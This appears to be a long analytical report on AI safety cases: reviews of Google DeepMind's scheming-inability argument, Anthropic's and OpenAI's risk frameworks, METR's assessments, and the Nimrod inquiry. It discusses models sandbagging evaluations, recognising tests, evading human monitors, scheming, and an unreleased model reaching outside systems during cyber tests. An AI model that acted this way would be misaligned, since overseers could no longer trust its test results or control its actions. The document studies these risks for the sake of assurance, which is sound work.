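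Google DeepMind had mostly questioned its own measurements and its comparison between AI and employees. The reviewers raised all the objections to the top claim and to the claim that severe harm needs both abilities. This is a good argument for outside review, since a team that has spent months measuring two abilities is unlikely to ask whether those are the right ones to measure.

Google DeepMind called its own defeaters important but expected the case to hold in the near future. It didn't assess the risk from each defeater or explain why that risk was acceptable, so the defeaters don't qualify as residual doubts under Assurance 2.0.

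#### Lacking one ability or both

The reviewers recommend replacing the claim that the model lacks at least one of the two abilities with a claim that it lacks both. They argue that a model with only one could still cause severe harm. For example, users might tell the relevant facts to a model with little awareness of its situation.

The objection is to the first premise, that severe harm requires both abilities. If that premise is true, the "or" is valid, because lacking either ability is enough to prevent the harm. But if one ability can be enough, the developer has to show that the model lacks both, which is much harder. Suppose someone is 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks awareness, and the two are independent. They can then be 96% confident that it lacks at least one, but only 64% confident that it lacks both. Google DeepMind would have struggled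 to show that its model lacked both, because the model matched humans on two stealth tests.

The 96% would itself be too high, because both branches infer inability from poor test results. A model that deliberately did badly could therefore mislead the evaluators about both abilities at once.

Showing that the model lacks both abilities would still not establish Google DeepMind's top claim as worded. Two of the reviewers' four routes to severe harm start with ordinary human failings. One example requires neither stealth nor awareness from the coding agent involved. An engineer gives the agent too much access, a colleague approves a change without noticing that it makes an outage more likely, and the outage brings down services that hospitals and airlines depend on.

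Narrowing the top claim to scheming, which the reviewers suggested as one possible repair, would probably help more than changing the "or". The first premise would then be much more plausible, because a model can't hide a plan from its overseers without some idea that they exist. The remaining dispute would be about how much stealth and awareness a scheming model needs.

### What accidents show about deliberate harm

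The reviewers looked for counterexamples to the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost more than $460 million.

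The CrowdStrike incident refutes the claim as worded, but the Knight Capital loss does not, because it was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold.

However, both were accidents, and Google DeepMind's argument is about deliberate harm. A saboteur has to find a harmful change, make it look normal and avoid suspicion at least until the damage is done, while someone who makes an innocent mistake has no intentions to hide and doesn't choose what goes wrong. Software companies also release huge numbers of updates, and very few cause disasters, so two famous failures are weak evidence of how often a deliberate attempt would succeed.

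The accidents show that a single approved change can cause enormous damage. A checker that overlooks an accidental harmful change would presumably overlook an identical deliberate one. This is good evidence that causing such damage doesn't require *top* human-level stealth, because access to an important system and a weak check may be enough, but it is poor evidence that no stealth is needed at all.

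The reviewers mention only in passing a more relevant case, that of the French bank Société Générale, which lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 on unauthorised bets that one of its traders had concealed. The trader deliberately deceived the bank under ordinary oversight, and the loss was well above the threshold. The case doesn't show how skilled the trader was compared with the best human deceivers, but a systematic study of such insiders would test Google DeepMind's premise better than a list of software accidents.

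The reviewers also checked the two works Google DeepMind cited for its claim of expert consensus on situational awareness. One supports the view that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but doesn't say how much. The other also discusses ways training can go wrong without any situational awareness. The reviewers concluded that the literature shows awareness is relevant to safety and a matter of degree, but doesn't identify a minimum level needed for severe harm.

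### Moderate and weak support

The reviewers weighed the evaluations using the idea behind confirmation measures, but gave their answers in words because they thought the probabilities were too subjective. The two people who did this found that it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but that the ratings were not directly useful.

They found moderate support for two narrow claims, that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on these tests or the aware behaviour that the tests measure. They found only weak support for the claims the safety case needs, which are that the model lacks these abilities in deployment.

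The number of tests makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Nine of the eleven awareness tests are variations on one task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model that fails one of the nine for a reason unrelated to awareness, such as giving up too early, may well fail the others for the same reason. The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests gave the claim real support and two counted weakly against it. The fifth was hard to interpret because a model could fail it through poor planning.

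Agent X has the same problem in the step from G2, its results on suite T, to G1, its behaviour on customers' systems.

A model that fails almost every test of an ability is less likely to have that ability than one that passes them, so critics could go too far in dismissing such results. Whether this weak support is enough depends on how bad the harm would be. The reviewers judged the stakes to be high because the possible harm was severe, the model might reach systems with billions of users, and people might not be able to stop it in time.

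### The three counter-cases

None of the three argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro will cause severe harm, only that Google DeepMind has not shown that it couldn't.

**Evaluations.** The reviewers give six reasons why the tests can't show that the model lacks the two abilities, and they consider any one of them sufficient if it is strong enough:

- The model may have underperformed deliberately.
- The awareness tests cover too little.
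- The stealth tests provide less evidence than their number suggests.
- No amount of testing from the outside can show that failures are as rare as one in a billion.
- The tests record what a model does, so they can't distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that has it but doesn't act on it.
- Google DeepMind never explains why tests of behaviour are enough without other kinds of evidence.

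The first and fifth overlap, since both concern a model that could have passed but didn't. The fourth would defeat any safety case about severe harm that relied on testing alone, so it is little help in judging these particular tests. The second and third are more useful to Google DeepMind, which could respond by writing better tests.

**Human oversight.** The case doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut the model down. The reviewers argue that AI may produce more work than people can check, that many copies of one model may share the same fault, and that people tend to trust automated systems too much. If AI also helps write the software that monitors AI, the monitoring may no longer be independent.

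This is probably the strongest of the three. Top human-level stealth is necessary only if oversight is good, yet the case contains almost no evidence about oversight. This may also be the easiest of the three to answer, because a company can describe its oversight and measure how many planted problems its staff catch.

The reviewers argue that test results alone can't justify deployment. They say the company must also show that it controls changes to the model, protects its evaluation software, gives people the authority to stop a release, and maintains a good safety culture. Other safety-critical industries expect such evidence. But the paper's omission of this evidence doesn't show that Google DeepMind lacks any of these things. Their objection to the paper holds only if the company used it to justify deployment, because the company would then have had the burden of proof.

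### What the structured steps added

The reviewers informally compared their first reading with the structured work that followed. After the first reading, they already agreed that the case was incomplete. Their combined initial notes contained many of the concerns they later developed, and reviewers with more experience of AI, evaluations and safety assurance noticed more.

At the end, they returned to these notes and found four significant points that six weeks of structured review had not taken further:

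- The case considers whether the model can scheme, but not whether it tends to.
- It treats the ability to scheme as something a model either has or lacks, although a model could have it in part.
- A model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- Google DeepMind calls the case an inability argument, but its reliance on human oversight makes it look like a control argument.

The structured steps therefore added more detail than new suspicions. They helped the reviewers tie each objection to a particular claim and notice the repetition among the awareness tests, and led them to check citations and find counterexamples. A developer can do much more with "nine of these eleven tests are nearly the same" than with "the tests look narrow". But the method also drew the reviewers' attention away from some good ideas, presumably because they were working through the argument as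 Google DeepMind had laid it out.

Two of the neglected points turned out to matter. One was the models' tendencies, which later work measured. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios and that Gemini 3 models showed notably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5. The other was the distinction between inability and control, which became central when some of the same authors tried to reuse the case for another company.

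The comparison is only suggestive. The reviewers had studied CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before their first reading, so the method had already influenced that reading. They also didn't publish their original notes, so nobody else can count how many objections appeared only later. A team that wants to know what a method adds should save its first list of objections and publish it alongside the final one.

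### Limits of the review

Google DeepMind clarified the top claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from public documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that meaningful assurance requires independent access to a company's non-public information. This review supports that argument, because the reviewers had to create their own definition of severe harm, model of the system and list of routes to harm, any of which Google DeepMind might already have had. With closer contact, the reviewers could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents.

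The review also had no comparison group. Six equally qualified people who spent four person-months on the case without Assurance 2.0 might have found as much, or found different things. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, co-created Assurance 2.0 and helped design the review, and the team assessed the value of its own work. Readers can still check most of the objections against the published case, but the review is weak evidence that Assurance 2.0 works better than other methods.

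The reviewers couldn't resolve the most serious uncertainty, which is whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as exploratory research. Later documents suggest it was research. In September 2025 Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and for illustration only. Two months later, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gave the model's scores as 3 of 11 on awareness challenges and 1 of 4 on stealth challenges. The company added that it did not yet tie such tests to explicit criteria for accepting risk.

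The reviewers nevertheless explicitly applied the standard they would expect for a deployment decision. If the case was research, it is unfair to criticise it for lacking a hazard log or a description of the company's safety culture. The objections to its logic and evidence stand either way, because a research paper's claims should also follow from its tests.

### Rebuilding the case for RobotCorp

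In August 2026 Stephen Barrett, who had led the review, and Bloomfield published a follow-up with four colleagues. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* concerns RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share workspaces with people. RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write its robots' software. Over 12 weeks a team of four played both the experts who prepare the safety case and the managers who rely on it.

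They first tried to use Google DeepMind's case as a ready-made component but couldn't. It covered Google's internal deployments, and RobotCorp would be buying the model without the people and procedures that oversee it at Google. It also concerned harms above about $1 billion, by the reviewers' definition, whereas RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. And it still had unresolved defeaters.

Suppliers in other safety-critical industries tell their customers under what conditions a component is safe to use and how it can fail. The authors want AI developers to do the same. This seems reasonable, because otherwise thousands of customers will each have to investigate the same model with less information than its developer has.

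The team built a new argument around RobotCorp's own controls, which include physical limits on the robots that software can't override and checks on the agent's code before it enters the product. The inherited assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on people had no number attached, so no measurement could count against it. The team replaced it with a claim that the checks catch at least a proportion E of deliberately planted harmful changes. This is an improvement, because RobotCorp could plant 200 such changes and count how many get through. However, the team didn't give E a value, and it had no evidence yet for any of the new controls.

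The team therefore changed the decision facing RobotCorp's head of product development from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep paying for work on the controls. This was an honest response to the lack of evidence, but any weak safety case can be accepted if its authors are free to choose an easier decision. The new decision also required comparing the cost of the controls with the expected gains in productivity, which the team didn't do.

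#### Testing the decision-maker

The follow-up mainly proposes assessing whether the person making the decision understands it. Its concern is that companies under time pressure, using AI to help write documents, will produce impressive safety cases that nobody there really understands. It proposes that the decision-maker write a "Personal Understanding Statement" covering four subjects: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and the reasons for choosing it over the alternatives. The decision-maker should be able to reason about each subject, explain it, predict the effects of changes, challenge it and revise it.

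The team designed tests of these abilities. In one, an expert plants an error in the safety case and the decision-maker has to find it. In another, the decision-maker predicts what would happen to the argument if the checks on code proved unreliable, and an expert compares the prediction with the answer. A third requires a one-page explanation that a production-line worker could follow.

Decision-makers may rely on other people's understanding, but they have to say where they do and why that trust is justified. They also keep a register of what they don't understand and note whether the decision depends on it. An executive approving agent X probably doesn't need to know how the language model works internally, but does need to know why the company thinks its tests resemble customers' work.

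Nobody has taken the tests yet, so it is unclear whether they can distinguish people who understand a safety case from people who have only read it carefully. The trial also divided the four subjects among four people, whereas a real decision-maker would have to understand all of them. Even so, writing the statements made the participants admit gaps in their understanding of an argument they had helped to write. One participant warned that a well-built argument can make people feel they understand it before they do.

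#### The missing derivation

RobotCorp's top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Harm is unacceptable if it costs more than $10 million, kills anyone or injures more than one person. Agent X's limit is also 1 in 10,000, but it applies to each task.

The team split this allowance equally between harm that involves human malice and harm that doesn't, then split the second half equally between mistakes and scheming. That gives scheming 1 in 40,000. But the case then assigns all of it to scheming through the robots' software, which leaves nothing for scheming that harms RobotCorp in other ways, such as through its financial systems.

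A more basic problem is that the team never explained where the 1 in 10,000 limit came from. It is less strict than it may sound. If 1,000 similar companies each operated exactly at that limit, and their risks were independent, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one unacceptable harm every three months. RobotCorp could have based the limit on the risk it already accepts from code written by people, or on the number of workers near its robots. The value of E also depends on this limit, so without a derivation nobody can say how good the checks on code need to be.

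The team listed the missing derivation as an open defeater of moderate severity. The participant responsible for understanding the decision took it more seriously, recording that they did not understand the derivation at all and that the decision depended on it. Under the proposed method, a decision-maker in that position must come to understand the derivation, justify relying on somebody who does, or not decide. The second option was unavailable because nobody had derived the number.

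## How AI developers use safety arguments in decisions

The leading AI developers mostly set thresholds for capability, whereas RobotCorp had a numerical limit on harm, though nobody could say where it came from. The developers' frameworks describe what a dangerous model could do, such as help a novice make a known biological weapon, and what the company will do once a model reaches that point. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, these policies also include conditions for halting development and deployment if the safeguards are too weak for the risk.

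A capability threshold determines when a company needs an argument for going ahead, but not what the argument has to establish. The table compares three developers' public commitments with the parts of a full safety case.

| Part of a safety case | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable | Safeguards have made the risk from each critical capability acceptable | The risk in each of four areas is at a stated level, such as "low" |
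| Explicit sub-claims | Capability tiers and test results, mostly in prose | Test results; a full hierarchy only in research such as the scheming case | Eight numbered claims about misalignment, two of them divided further |
| What would overturn the claim | Foreseeable conditions, which the company undertakes to write down | Alert thresholds on capability tests | A threshold for the speed of research, and a list of limitations |
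| Who accepts it | Company leaders, each with a veto over training runs | A corporate governance body | Anthropic, whose Long-Term Benefit Trust may ask for outside review |

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026, after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal cyber tests. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer reinforces behaviour that scores well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published six weeks later on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational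 north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is harder to anticipate than an aircraft's or a reactor's.

The timing partly addresses Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI developers write safety cases only at release. A model can do damage during training, as the August incident showed.

卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes the procedure:

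1. The training team writes a case covering how it trains the model to behave well, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Another employee writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the chief scientist, the head of safety and the head or a vice-president of research, and any one of them can veto the run.
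4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
5. If somebody finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a prepared plan to pause all the affected runs.

Much of this matches what the assurance literature recommends. The dissent report is a small counter-case, and under the pause plan a claim can lose its status, which stops the work. The individual vetoes are also useful, as long as the reviewers think independently. If each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, independently of the others, the chance that at least one notices it is 88%. If all three rely on the same dissent report, that chance could be close to 50%.

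The guidelines are weaker on what a safety case should claim. OpenAI presents them as best practices that ought to form part of a case, so, as with the aircraft software guidelines, a team could follow every one without saying what they establish together. A usable top claim might be "During the next four weeks of run R, the model will not reach any system outside its test environment." One unauthorised connection would refute it, and the leaders would know what they were approving.

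OpenAI was still introducing the guidelines internally when it published them, so their effect on decisions is unclear. A dissent report also depends on staff feeling free to dissent. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI abruptly dismissed all three of them and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. The letter gives only their side of a dispute, and they acknowledge that other versions are circulating. But if staff believe that open disagreement is risky, the company will probably get milder dissent reports.

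### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's rules for release

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out the company's legal commitments for released models. The company sorts models into tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. If that risk is too high, the company doesn't deploy the model. It also commits to documenting why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification.

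At least for capabilities, OpenAI rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is below a threshold. When it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed one, as with Astra's cyber skills, it has treated the model as having done so. It also treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by making a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were, rather than relying on test scores alone. This flexibility is useful because a rigid rule might clear a model that had low scores but had shown experts an obvious new danger. But outsiders can't check a holistic judgment without seeing the reasons for it, and OpenAI's framework doesn't require those reasons to be set out as claims and sub-claims.

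OpenAI will update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk. A serious incident or further training that changes the model's abilities could count. For its most capable models, the company also decides every six months whether an update is necessary. It won't consider one necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. That exception seems too generous, because the release may be delayed and customers may keep using the old model afterward.

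Google DeepMind made safety cases part of its release process earlier. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, and a corporate governance body must judge the case adequate before general release. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the requirement also covers large-scale internal use.

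This specifies both the document and the people who accept it, but not what would make a case adequate. The public mostly sees summaries of test results, such as the Gemini 3 Pro report.

A model that stays below every critical level doesn't trigger this requirement. Its release therefore depends on an inability argument, which the company may never set out in full. The framework requires the most explicit reasoning once a danger has appeared, although the judgement that none has appeared can be just as uncertain.

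### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes the longest arguments of the three. In its 2025 pilot report, it claimed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also applied the claim to future models within a stated scope.

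Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is closer to a safety case in form. Its argument about misalignment has eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is in effect the side-warrant that the list of dangers is complete. Making this often unstated assumption a numbered claim lets critics challenge it directly.

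Claim 3 is that severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour and is unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". It has four supports. Anthropic considers such misalignment unlikely given its experience with earlier models, somewhat unlikely given its experiments with deliberately bad training, somewhat unlikely given how it trained these models, and unlikely given its tests of them. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 40%. If the four doubts are independent, multiplying them leaves a doubt of 0.6%. If a single weakness, such as an inability to recognise well-hidden misalignment in any model, could undermine all four supports, the doubt could remain at 20%.

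Anthropic also lists limitations, including "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". In other words, models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks. This is a defeater, but it would become a falsifier only if Anthropic set a numerical threshold, such as the share of tests a model would have to recognise before the results no longer counted as evidence.

In its August 2026 risk report, which covers February to July, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's summary (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). It also raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering that one of its classifiers had had a gap for eleven months. The company was therefore willing to revise a published claim when its evidence changed, although the gap also shows that an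 accepted claim can depend for months on a safeguard that isn't working.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in the company's governance, may request an external review of the company's risk report, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so. The report does include a review by Claude. That review might catch mistakes, but it is hardly independent, because Claude is the model family under assessment.

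METR has reviewed several of the reports by agreement with Anthropic, on varying terms. For its review of the August misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the reviewers worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process. But when a developer can veto publication, readers can't tell how many unfavourable reviews they would otherwise have seen.

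#### A correct conclusion with inadequate support

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic claimed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with few respondents and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

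METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR's objection was an undercutting defeater, because it challenged the report's argument while accepting the conclusion.

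Another METR objection, which soon became more important, was that Anthropic's argument focused on full automation and did not account for the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research well before then.

### How METR challenged the August report

Anthropic's policy now has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI development. The concern is that a company whose models help build their successors may lose track of its own work. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if one model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets it if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of improvement, so that one year brings two years' worth of progress at the baseline rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead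 to further acceleration.

In the public August report, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators showed an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic had added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

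METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording, "less than 2", was therefore true of the estimate but misleading about how close it was to the threshold. The same wording would describe a factor of 1.2, which would not be worrying. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

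#### The wider assessment

On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave the evaluators benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers between 12 August and 29 October. METR did not ask for access to the unreleased models and did not get it.

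Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. In the main analysis, scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose at 1.9 times their earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Estimates under other assumptions about task difficulty ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

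METR also had to decide how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation, and thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, its subjective estimate was that AI caused roughly 80% of the increase. Anthropic's staff had said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR was right to give this little weight, because a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still wait just as long for the results.

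Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that publishing it could help other developers speed up. That reason is credible, and the secrecy may even reduce risk. But readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of examining the argument, and METR said that readers had to do this more than was ideal.

#### What Anthropic declared

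Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so its changing position also appears in its filings with the US financial regulator.

| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| 14 August | The public risk report puts the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may notice a significant acceleration only after it has happened |
| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened in the past, and that it may "imminently meet" the threshold |
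| 5 November | METR publishes its review and its wider assessment |
| 9 November | Anthropic states that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
| 10 November | It declares that it has met the threshold |

The last two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall direction. Zinner reports that Anthropic based the declaration on its rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

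The dates don't show that METR caused the change. Anthropic had already warned on 2 November that it might soon meet the threshold, although METR had finished gathering evidence by then and the two had presumably discussed it. METR's figure of 1.97 also came from Anthropic's private data. METR compared the public claim with data the company already had and reported that the claim left out something important. A reviewer who had only the public report could not have done this.

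The episode also exposes a gap in the threshold, which specifies a factor of 2 but not how certain the company must be. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would meet the threshold if the evidence only has to be consistent with a factor of 2, but not if it has to rule out anything lower. People did read the evidence differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. For a warning threshold, the company should have to rule out the danger, and it should state this requirement before it has any results.

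Letting Anthropic act on expectations is sensible, because the research behind faster progress is over by the time that progress appears in benchmark scores. But forecasts are harder to check than measurements. The company hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

It is also unclear what the declaration changes. The measures Zinner describes include closer records of AI development, security research, alignment assessments and externally reviewed risk reports, but none of them is a halt. The policy also has stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. On 10 November, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

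### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, also starts from competition. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the company's founders, propose that developers agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human abilities, and raise those limits as safety and human capabilities improve. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before going further. Under a shared rule, a developer would lose less by waiting, because its rivals would have to meet the same standard.

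One proposed measure of progress is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Perplexity is objective, but developers would have to agree on details such as how to divide the text. If a rival's model divides the same passage into twice as many pieces and gives the whole passage the same probability, its perplexity is only about 2.8, although it predicts the text no better. Perplexity can also fail to reflect improvements from reinforcement learning or better tools, which may be why OpenAI wants to combine it with other tests.

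The first safety check OpenAI proposes would concern how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis by the website ai-today.org, notes that OpenAI specifies neither the first threshold nor the evidence needed to pass. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh on a first draft, but a developer cannot exceed a threshold that has not been set. Even if the threshold were set, a model's perplexity would show only when a safety case was due. Somebody would still have to decide what the case must establish about monitoring and which result would refute it.

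### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of that risk. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law lets companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

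SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a "justification" within 30 days. The justification must give the reasons for the change, but the law does not require a structured argument that a model is safe enough.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report justifying in detail why the risks are acceptable. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and explain how the company decided to proceed. OpenAI's promise to document such conditions closely follows this requirement.

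The Code's requirements cover a top claim, something like falsifiers, and the people who accept the result. But the Code doesn't prescribe a hierarchy of claims with a stated reason for each step, so a developer could comply with several pages of prose whose inferences the reader has to reconstruct. The Code also lets the developer choose how specific to make its conditions. A condition such as "The model's capabilities materially change" would be hard for a regulator to enforce, much harder than "An outside team gets past the safeguards in more than 2 of 500 attempts."

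Neither set of rules is aimed at companies that only rent a model, such as agent X's company. Its supplier might have to explain why the model poses no unacceptable risk of catastrophe, but even a correct explanation might give the company no information about how often agent X will delete a customer's database.

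## Whether structured safety cases improve judgement

Developers and regulators are adopting parts of the safety case because they believe people make better decisions when they have to write out their argument. The British armed forces made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, but four years later an aircraft with a recently finished safety case exploded in mid-air.

### The Nimrod inquiry

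On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, finished refuelling in flight over Afghanistan. Less than 90 seconds later, two alarms sounded. Six minutes after the first fire warning, the pilot of another aircraft saw the Nimrod explode, killing all 14 people on board. Investigators concluded that escaped fuel had come into contact with a hot pipe. The crew couldn't reach that part of the fuselage, and it had no automatic fire suppression.

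*The Nimrod Review* (2009) is the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave. Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The case presented the aircraft as safe, but BAE Systems, which did most of the work on it, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a fire starting at the hot pipe, was both open and unclassified. The review found that BAE Systems deliberately didn't tell its customer how much was unfinished. The Ministry of Defence's project team later classed H73 as "Tolerable", and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.

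Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the manufacturers had modified the aircraft in about 1979 and 1989, and both changes added to the fire risk. The RAF also began using its Nimrods much more heavily in the late 1990s, when they were already old. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which should have made somebody look at H73 again.

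The fire hazard was already on the list, so a better search for defeaters would not have been enough. A rule that open doubts block acceptance would have helped more, at least at the handover in 2004, but the project team could still have satisfied it by rating the hazard tolerable, as it did. Somebody who knew the aircraft needed to check the grounds for that rating. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that the engineers and aircrew at the Nimrods' base had no part in writing the safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed.

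Haddon-Cave lists a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. The safety cases gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, consultants wrote about aircraft they had never seen, and auditors checked the process instead of the content. He also saw GSN diagrams that were yards long, and he warns that an author who sets out to show that something is safe can let that conclusion shape the argument. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard several of these complaints years earlier, including one from a former railway inspector who said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails".

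Even so, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended that the ministry keep them. He wanted them to be shorter and written in-house with the people who operate the equipment. He also wanted them renamed "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. The ministry kept them, and its guidance, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on their pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod example.

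The review concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident. This is plausible, but any other kind of competent inspection might have done the same. The disaster shows that an organisation can complete a safety case without thinking about safety, but it can't show whether the ministry would have done better with a different method.

### Leveson's objection

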